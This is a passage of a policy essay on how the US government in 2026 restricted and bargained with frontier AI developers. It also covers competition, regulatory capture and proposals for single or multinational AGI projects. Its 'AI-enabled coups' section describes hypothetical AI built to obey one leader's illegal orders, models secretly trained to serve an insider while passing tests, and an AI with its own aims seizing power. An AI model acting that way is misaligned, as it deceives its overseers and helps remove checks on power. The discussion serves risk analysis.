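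| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to have met and checked whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The White House describes the last item only as an aim, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone had examined a model.

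### Who decided, and what a company could challenge

| Step in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | What a company could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action against Anthropic, February | The president and the Pentagon | Government purchasing powers | The designation, in court |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president; the NSA director designates models | General presidential authority, with no specific law cited | Little, because the order creates no enforceable rights |
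| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The Commerce Secretary | Export-control law | The directive, in court |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the administration's request | None cited | Nothing, because there was no public order |
| Review framework, August | Administration officials, after talks with developers | Executive Order 14409 | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
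| Accord, 29 September | The president and six companies | None | Nothing, because it imposes no legal duties |

Anthropic was treated more harshly than OpenAI, but it at least had a written directive that it and its customers could dispute. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Forecast International warns against assuming that such a case would succeed, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. An ordinary lawsuit also takes much longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

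OpenAI could have refused the request, but it would have risked an order like the one Anthropic received. A newcomer that wanted GPT-5.6 for its own product had even less recourse, because it was not a party to the arrangement and there was no rule to explain why the selected partners had the model and it didn't.

### What discretion does to competition

Companies with access to officials can negotiate terms and learn early what officials want. Leading developers took part in the August briefing, and one reportedly drafted the Accord. According to the Just Security article on the June order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. That advice is sensible where no criteria exist, but companies that already employ people in Washington can follow it more easily.

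Uncertainty about release dates also hurts newcomers more than incumbents. A start-up that spends $5 million a month needs a reserve of $5 million if it knows that a review takes 30 days. If it knows only that officials and trusted partners might have exclusive access to the model for up to four months, it needs $20 million or risks running out of money. An incumbent that can call the reviewers may learn that its wait will be three weeks.

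The apparent exemption for open-weight models partly offsets this. Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up can publish a model without a review. But some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval. A bank that has to justify its choice of supplier might well prefer an approved model, even if the review tested only hacking and not whether the product suited a bank.

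For now, the Accord binds only the six companies that made it, so it adds costs only for incumbents. It could become a barrier to newcomers if Congress required every frontier developer to follow the standards and best practices that the six companies have agreed to set at regular meetings. Newcomers would then have to meet rules written by their established competitors. A start-up with three directors, all founders or investors, would need to recruit independent directors for the oversight committee.

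The article in Just Security argues that discretion may suit large companies better than a comprehensive law, as long as they are confident of their influence. Anthropic's experience shows how much depends on that condition. Although it was a leading developer, the government first tried to drive it out of federal work and then made it withdraw its best products. Officials worked with several leading developers but coerced this one, so it is wrong to describe the relationship as an alliance between the state and "the incumbents". Anthropic later signed the Accord alongside the others.

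The possibility of punishment can influence companies even if the government never punishes them. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from two models. A government order suspending both for 19 days would cost it about $1 billion. If refusing an official request raised the chance of such an order from 5% to 30%, the refusal would cost about $260 million on average. Most companies would accept a fairly inconvenient request to avoid that. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects labs to "constantly be looking over their shoulder" for creative uses of the law.

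So far there is little sign that these interventions changed which companies lead the market. OpenAI's limited launch lasted 12 days. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the same year that the government blacklisted Anthropic and switched off its models. Foreign competitors may have gained more, since Z.ai used the shutdown to advertise a model that no American official could withdraw. But revenue figures wouldn't show a start-up that never launched because it couldn't find out the rules, or a company that quietly dropped a condition from a government contract.

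### Favouritism, documented and feared

The Center for American Progress describes three ways a president could use this system. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. They could block one company's model but allow the release of one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could also secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of approval. The think tank presents the first two as hypothetical and the third as easy to imagine. There is no public evidence that any of them has happened.

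The suspicion that the government singled out Anthropic is better supported. The same administration acted against the company twice in four months, after an open quarrel, and did not publicly explain why it covered only Anthropic's models. But security officials had another reason to start with Anthropic, because the company itself had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities. They also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although OpenAI had just taken on the kind of Pentagon work that Anthropic had lost. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

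The government treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order afterwards. That could be because of OpenAI's better relations with the government, or only because officials learned of the problem with Anthropic's models after people had started using them. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the government published its evidence against Fable 5 and the results of the same tests on GPT-5.6.

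## How a few developers could become a danger to political freedom

A president who can switch off an AI model still depends on civil servants, soldiers and taxpayers, and has to face courts and voters. The fear about concentrated AI development is that AI could remove much of that dependence. The argument has four steps. First, only a few developers remain at the frontier. Second, their best models pull far ahead of anything other people can use. Third, a handful of people, in a company or a government, decide what those models do. Fourth, the models replace the staff and soldiers who have restrained past rulers by refusing to cooperate.

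### The four steps and what misuse controls do to them

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 to 47. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts the developers that offer the lowest price at some level of quality, and their number rose from two to eight in three years. A cheap, mediocre model can qualify, so the eight are not equally capable. Models usually hold such a position for only a few months. But the OECD expects growing risks to competition from the concentration of chips, data and skills.

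Whether leading developers extend their lead depends largely on how far AI can automate AI research. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a possible feedback loop in which better models help build still better ones. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when automation makes its research ten times as fast, while its rivals continue at the old pace. Three months later, the leader has done what would have taken 30 months at the old pace and its rivals have done three months of work, so its lead has grown to 30 months. But the rivals might automate their own research soon afterwards, or the feedback loop might fade.

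Even without any rule, developers can have exclusive access to their newest models, because they use them before selling them. Misuse controls add to this exclusivity, since trusted access and reviews before release keep the most capable models with a few organisations. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of private companies could decide who works at the frontier. A model open to 200 hospitals, banks and agencies is still much less exclusive than one that only three executives can use without safeguards. Most safeguards restrict customers but don't stop the people who run the company from using an unrestricted version.

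Whether AI replaces staff and soldiers depends mostly on what armies and employers buy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers can resign, strike or talk to a journalist. Governments also have a financial reason to look after citizens who work and pay taxes. 80,000 Hours fears that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most public revenue. That is a long way off, since Anthropic's run-rate revenue of $81 billion is less than 0.1% of world output.

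| Step | How misuse controls can strengthen it | How they can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer frontier developers | Delay and the risk of refusal deter newcomers | Official approval can help an unknown developer find customers |
| A wider gap | Limits on open weights, chips and distillation slow the followers | A cap on frontier capability would let followers catch up |
| Exclusive access | Vetting and pre-release reviews keep the best models with few people | Rules on internal use restrict the developer's own staff |
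| Replacement of staff and soldiers | Almost no effect | Contract terms against autonomous weapons or surveillance can slow it |

No step makes the next one certain. If each step had an even chance of happening after the earlier ones, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 16. But the steps can also reinforce each other. For example, a company with exclusive access to the best model could use it to lobby for rules that keep rivals out. The first step isn't strictly necessary, since a government could commandeer the models of several competing companies.

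### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) examines how the leaders of a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power. An ordinary coup needs many people: officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, and officials to keep the state running afterwards. If AI could do this work, the plotters would have to persuade far fewer people.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single person. A head of state could have military systems built to follow the leader's orders, even illegal ones. These systems would obey an order to fire on a parliament, which human soldiers might refuse.

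An AI model's loyalty could also be secret. An insider at an AI company might train a model to serve them but behave normally in tests. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the new model could end up with the same loyalty. Years later, an army might buy a descendant of the model without knowing that it would follow the insider's orders.

The third danger is that a few people have sole use of models that outclass everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. They could use these models to break into an army's systems and disable them or take them over. They wouldn't need to control the whole army. 80,000 Hours points to past coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

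Having several developers helps most against secret loyalties in AI models. Rivals have the skill and the motive to expose a compromised model, and if an army buys equally from three developers, any one of them could compromise only a third of its systems, though a third might be enough to seize power. Competition protects less against openly loyal AI, because a government can go to another supplier if one refuses, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

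Some misuse controls would make a coup harder. Strong security around a model's weights hinders both thieves and insiders who want to tamper with the weights. However, 80,000 Hours notes that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

These scenarios describe possible futures, and no such coup has happened. 80,000 Hours says that mature democracies almost never have coups of any kind. Armies may test AI carefully before trusting it with weapons, and plotters may fear that it would turn on them. A participant in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that this fear is justified, because plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it. A system with aims of its own could then take power for itself. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven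 Power Concentration* also covers slower routes, including mass surveillance, targeted repression and the gradual erosion of democracy.

### One AI project or several

Some proposals would deliberately leave only one frontier developer. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a national project, accepts that this would concentrate power in unprecedented ways. It calls for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked. That model isn't entirely reassuring, because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone.

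Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. A single project would end the race between Western companies. But regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's models. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, unless China responded by pooling its own. It might also be politically hard to stop a project founded to beat China.

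The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more valuable target. The effect on power is clearer, because fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI widely. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it would be free to change that policy.

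Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" but calls its piece a rough research note and lists several ways the conclusion could be wrong. For example, a single project may be the only kind that can be made secure enough, or the chance that AI escapes human control may be so high that preventing it matters more than preventing tyranny.

Some supporters say rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that there is room for a second developer if revenue is more than double the cost of training. In the market entry model used earlier for compliance costs, a second developer could break even only if a monopolist would earn at least 2.25 times its fixed cost, because competition also lowers the price. A very profitable monopoly would therefore attract a challenger unless the law kept challengers out.

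Forethought's newer note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favours a monopoly shared by several democracies. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights.

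An allied project would restrain an American president more than a purely national one would, but its safeguards would have to constrain the country that hosts half the machines and has the most votes. The draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and members would have to agree on a definitive one by 2045 at the latest. While it lasted, it would be stricter than any of the licensing bills, because no other developer in the member countries could get permission to train a frontier model. Belfield thinks a national project would be the most secure option but warns that it could undermine democracy and provoke other countries. An allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company.

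The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers jointly create a new AI developer, because the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The project would give other countries an alternative supplier, but it would also add a competitor to the AI race.

Public ownership could take quite different forms. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national labs if they fail financially. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats control as more important than formal ownership. A government that can stop a private company's releases already has part of the power nationalisation would bring.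 *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a badly designed central project could do more damage than the present arrangement.

### What fewer developers would make safer

Fewer developers would be easier to inspect. An agency with 60 evaluators could send 12 to each of five developers but only three to each of 20. Thieves would also have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10% with five developers and 33% with 20. This advantage would shrink if the remaining developers attracted more determined thieves. If one project replaced the five but its own risk rose from 2% to 10%, the overall chance of a theft would be about the same as before.

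Developers might also take more care if they had fewer competitors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the experts rated competition between developers or states as severe, on average, as dangerous AI capabilities (3.49 out of 5). A sole developer would have no rival to beat to market. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against centralising AI development in a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

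80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, but says there are other ways to reduce the risk. It also worries that if developers expected only one of them to survive, each might take greater risks to win.

### Nonproliferation and its critics

A small group of developers can prevent misuse only while dangerous abilities stay within the group. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that these abilities will stay there in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

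Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks that trying to stop the spread indefinitely is the wrong goal. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective over time.

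Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone else. Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. She supports limited delays in open release because they lengthen the buffer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They argued for it in *AI as Normal Technology* and defend that argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which could be destroyed by one breakthrough that makes training cheap. Their example of resilience is defenders'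 use of software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and are freely available, and defenders adopted them as part of their routine work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that controls will escalate. If limits on chips don't keep dangerous models scarce, a government may go on to require licences, restrict open weights and perhaps limit researchers' movement. Each new control would give officials more power over who can build and use AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

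Supporters of restrictions can reply that society adapts too slowly. Only about five months separated Anthropic's Mythos from a Chinese open-weight model reported to be about as good at building cyberattacks. A power company that started replacing its control software when Mythos appeared, and needed 18 months to finish, would be exposed to the open model for 13 months. Delaying the open model by six months would cut that to seven. Biological defenses such as vaccines and better hospital ventilation could take much longer.

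Resilience also requires thousands of organisations to act, while a restriction can begin with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far to build resilience. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which also favours resilience, reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget by $700 million.

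The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor are answering, argues that AI is different because dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't foresee. Such dangers are hard to prepare for. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. Even Toner concedes that adaptation could fail if AI progresses very fast.

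Both camps can accept a delay of some months, but they differ more over what happens when it ends. A delay gives the chosen companies a head start, and a permanent list of approved users could then keep everyone else from ever catching up.

### How many developers would be best?

A simple formula shows how the two dangers pull in opposite directions. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let *n* be the number of frontier developers, *p* the risk of a misuse disaster that each one adds, and *M* the harm from such a disaster. Let *c* be the risk of a takeover with only one developer, and suppose that this risk falls to *c/n* with *n* developers. If *C* is the harm from a takeover, then

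*expected loss = n × p × M + (c/n) × C*

Each additional developer raises the first term and lowers the second. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*n = √(c × C / (p × M))*

The table uses *c* = 4% and shows the expected loss as a percentage of *M*.

| Developers | *p* = 1%, *C = M* | *p* = 1%, *C = 4M* | *p* = 0.5%, *C = 4M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 16.5% |
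| 2 | 4% | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 10% | 6% |

With *p* = 1%, the best number of developers is two if a takeover does as much harm as a misuse disaster, and four if it does four times as much. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophic results within five years, even with practical safeguards, at more than 10% for weapons and cyberattacks, and also at more than 10% for the centralisation of power. These figures are beliefs rather than observed frequencies. The survey's definition of catastrophic includes a $100 billion loss, so its figure for centralisation is not the probability of a dictatorship.

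The formula may also be wrong about how each risk changes with the number of developers. If one government controls every developer, adding more developers won't reduce the risk of a takeover. If an attacker needs only one model, the tenth developer may add much less misuse risk than the first.

Even so, the example shows why a control's effect on the number of developers matters. Suppose there are four developers and a takeover would be four times as harmful as a misuse disaster, so the expected loss is 8%. A control that halves *p* and keeps all four developers reduces the loss to 6%. If the same control drives out two of them, the loss rises to 9%, which is worse than having no control. If the two harms were equal, the control would reduce the loss from 5% to 3% whether or not it drove out two developers. Lowering *p* without lowering *n* reduces the expected loss whatever the other numbers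 are. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could do that for biological weapons, because DNA sellers, rather than AI developers, would have to check their customers.

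## Accusations of regulatory capture and how to test them

A company that expects to survive a costly safety rule has a reason to want it, because the rule may drive out competitors. Since 2023, critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of asking for regulation for this reason. The companies say they want it because their technology is dangerous. Both explanations can be true of the same proposal, and even a sincere proposal can entrench the company that makes it.

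### Theories of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which set out the classic theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it works mostly for their benefit. It can bring them subsidies, fixed prices, and barriers against newcomers and substitute products. Industries tend to win because a few companies each have a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses little. If a rule takes $300 million a year from 100 million customers and gives it to three companies, each company gains $100 million and each customer loses $3. The companies will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but very few customers will write to a legislator about a $3 loss.

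Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public often supports such rules. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to support it. In AI, a researcher who fears an engineered pandemic could be the Baptist, and the bootlegger could be a company with a large compliance department, which may well employ such researchers.

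Capture can also happen without a deliberate plan. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that regulators and other groups can't keep up. Another legal scholar, James Kwak, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they share its background, admire its success or know its people socially. An AI agency that hired its evaluators from Anthropic and OpenAI would be exposed to cultural capture even if they were all honest.

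Groups outside the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and health workers, could put pressure on a central AI agency. A rule that only a licensed lawyer may supervise a legal chatbot would protect lawyers from competition, though it might also protect clients.

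### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen said that companies influence which issues policymakers discuss. The experts also mentioned advocacy (13), influence over academic research (10), the management of information (9), the industry's high status (7), and its influence on the media (7). These counts reflect which channels the experts had noticed and don't measure how well each one works.

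The experts mainly fear that companies will benefit from light rules for themselves, which would leave the public exposed to misuse. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents, which is that companies benefit from heavy rules for their rivals, at the expense of competition.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. The team first listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, officials moving to jobs in industry, and exaggerated claims about technology. Two members then separately marked the mechanisms they saw in each article, and found 249 instances. The most common argument in favour of the industry's position was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by "red tape" at 15%. Most of what the study recorded was therefore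 companies resisting rules.

The figure of 249 doesn't measure how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared for its coverage of regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the result depends heavily on who chose the articles. The two readers initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35, though they later discussed every disagreement. The list of mechanisms is also so broad that it counts a company ignoring copyright law as an example of capture, although such a company may not have influenced any regulator.

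*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), by Thomas Metcalf, addresses the dispute over safety rules more directly. According to Dickinson, Metcalf gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. They make capture more likely in general, but they would help a company weaken a safety rule as much as turn one against its rivals.

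*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested for capture through one channel, public comments, by examining 2,664 of them on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. If businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's. For comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, while universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The result counts against information capture through public comments, but the study didn't cover private meetings, where a company can explain its views without writing anything down. Tran and colleagues also cite Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule which matches an industry's wishes doesn't prove capture, since regulators may have reached the same view for good reasons.

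### When industry makes the accusation

Companies that dislike a rule can attack it by saying that their competitors wrote it, a tactic sometimes called reverse regulatory capture. It works because voters who distrust large companies may then oppose a rule that would have restrained those companies. The accuser may be right, but chipmakers, start-up investors and developers of open models all stand to lose money from some safety rules, and they deserve as much suspicion as a closed developer that stands to gain.

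People who accuse AI developers of regulatory capture sometimes have investments that could gain from it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, said in September 2026 that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic were promoting was "very dangerous" and could create an oligopoly that controls policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) notes that Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic. If the rules protected Anthropic, he would profit from them, which makes his warning more credible. However, his investment firm also backs other technology companies that might have to comply with the rules.

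### Four questions to ask

Four questions help to distinguish a safety rule from a barrier to competition. They are more about the rule's effects and the proposer's behaviour than about motives, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

- Does the rule cost the proposer more than its rivals? Cost in proportion to revenue matters most here.
- Does the rule reach companies too small to pose the risk? What counts is whether their models are dangerous, and some small companies' models could be.
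- Did the proposer lobby for weaker text in private?
- Do critics without a financial stake support the rule?

Private lobbying is better evidence of a company's sincerity than a speech, because sincere and insincere companies give similar speeches. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of the companies calling for regulation are sincere, and that 20% of the sincere companies and 60% of the insincere ones privately ask for weaker text. The sincere ones might do so because they find the original unworkable. If a company is found to have asked for weaker text, the chance that it is insincere rises from 50% to 75%, so the request is evidence of insincerity but not proof.

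Support from people without a stake in a rule is good evidence that it could serve the public, but someone may still profit from it. In Yandle's example, Baptists sincerely supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers made money from the bans.

### Altman's call for licensing

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and led the market, so critics saw the proposal as an attempt to keep others from catching up. Altman replied that the rules should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source developers. He wrote soon afterwards that "regulatory capture is bad" and that regulators should leave models below the threshold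 alone.

Such a licence would have cost OpenAI money, and the company could have been refused one. But it would probably have burdened a well-funded challenger with no track record more, for the reasons that apply to any approval system. It is impossible to say whether it would have applied to harmless developers, because Altman gave no figure for the threshold.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of OpenAI with little reason to help the company, also supported the idea. He told the same hearing that AI needed something like the safety review for drugs. He wanted independent scientists to play a large part in it, which is different from letting leading developers design the tests.

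OpenAI's lobbying in Europe complicates the accusation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. A company that wanted regulation as a barrier might have welcomed the stricter classification, since it would have applied to competitors too. The lobbying better fits a company that supported regulation in general but resisted specific obligations. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had much stronger competition, and so more to gain from a barrier than in 2023. Its change of position is some evidence against the theory that it wanted one all along.

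### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates made nearly the opposite accusation, that the bill was too weak.

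*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the court would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft wouldn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

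Evaluators would examine developers and their models, but the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would make the rule less of a barrier to entry, since a start-up could buy a cheap evaluation as easily as Anthropic could. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. A single set of rules helps small developers, who have fewer lawyers to follow several state laws, but this one would replace stronger state laws.

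David Sacks, by contrast, criticized the draft as too broad. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he objected that it treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The two criticisms can both be true, because a bill can cover too many developers and still give the government too little power over the most dangerous models.

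An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, then gave a fuller reply, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted Anthropic's ideas as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the government needed to be able to halt models without being able to abuse that power. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws and was open to discussing the rest. On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes'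 *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with ordinary workplace hazards that Cimino used to justify going to court. Some AI disasters can't be undone, so he would let the government block a model first and allow a quick challenge afterwards. Anthropic's caution about that power is understandable, because officials had made it withdraw two models in June without publishing their evidence. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government.

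This is the best-documented case of a company asking in private for something weaker than its public position suggested. But the change would mainly have benefited any developer with a model worth blocking. The leak is good evidence that Anthropic put its own interests first in drafting the bill, but does little to show that it was trying to shut out smaller rivals. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and a company interested only in light regulation is unlikely to have added them.

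### The September slowdown and the cartel charge

In September 2026 Amodei made three proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

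Sacks told the companies that they could slow down if they wanted to, but that they shouldn't ask for anything in return. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his demand that they stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A cartel is an agreement among competitors to restrict what they sell or fix what they charge. Companies could profit from a similar agreement on AI development. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $10 billion on new models this year, mainly because the others will. If all four wait a year, none loses customers to the other three, and each saves $500 million at an interest rate of 5%, but customers wait a year longer for better models.

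Amodei's wording gave the charge some support. He wrote that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions". He was asking for official involvement, not a general suspension of antitrust law. Under an American doctrine named partly after *Pennington*, the mining case that Salop and Scheffman discuss, competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule even if they hope it will hurt other companies. But if they agreed among themselves to delay their products, they could be breaking the law, even if an official took part in the discussions.

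A slowdown agreement would protect the leading developers only if it also held back their followers. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed one in early December, so if only the leaders slowed down for a year, the open-weight model's developer would have ample time to catch up. Amodei's call to keep export controls would hold back Chinese developers, though he has long supported those controls on security grounds.

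The Patriot Post column, by the commentator Erick Erickson, goes further than Sacks. It points out that Anthropic's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation, and that Amodei proposed audits, which are a fixed cost, but said nothing about product liability. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own Claude model wrote almost all of the column, so its details need checking. For example, it says Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Jaan Tallinn did. The financial ties it describes are real, but they don't show who is influencing whom. Moskovitz and Tallinn both worried publicly about AI long before Anthropic existed, so concern about safety could explain the investment as well as the donations.

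Sacks also complained that METR, the nonprofit Amodei suggested as an evaluator, was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff. Independent critics who supported a slowdown didn't want the industry to control it either. Dave Karpf, who dislikes Sacks's position and wants regulation, objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Anthropic wasn't worried enough to delay its stock-market listing. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise favours regulation but wouldn't leave its design to Anthropic and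 OpenAI.

Sacks proposed product liability instead of an approval system. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that strict liability rules take effect in the EU on 9 December. Liability would not put the leading companies in charge of standards, but it would come too late for a disaster such as a pandemic.

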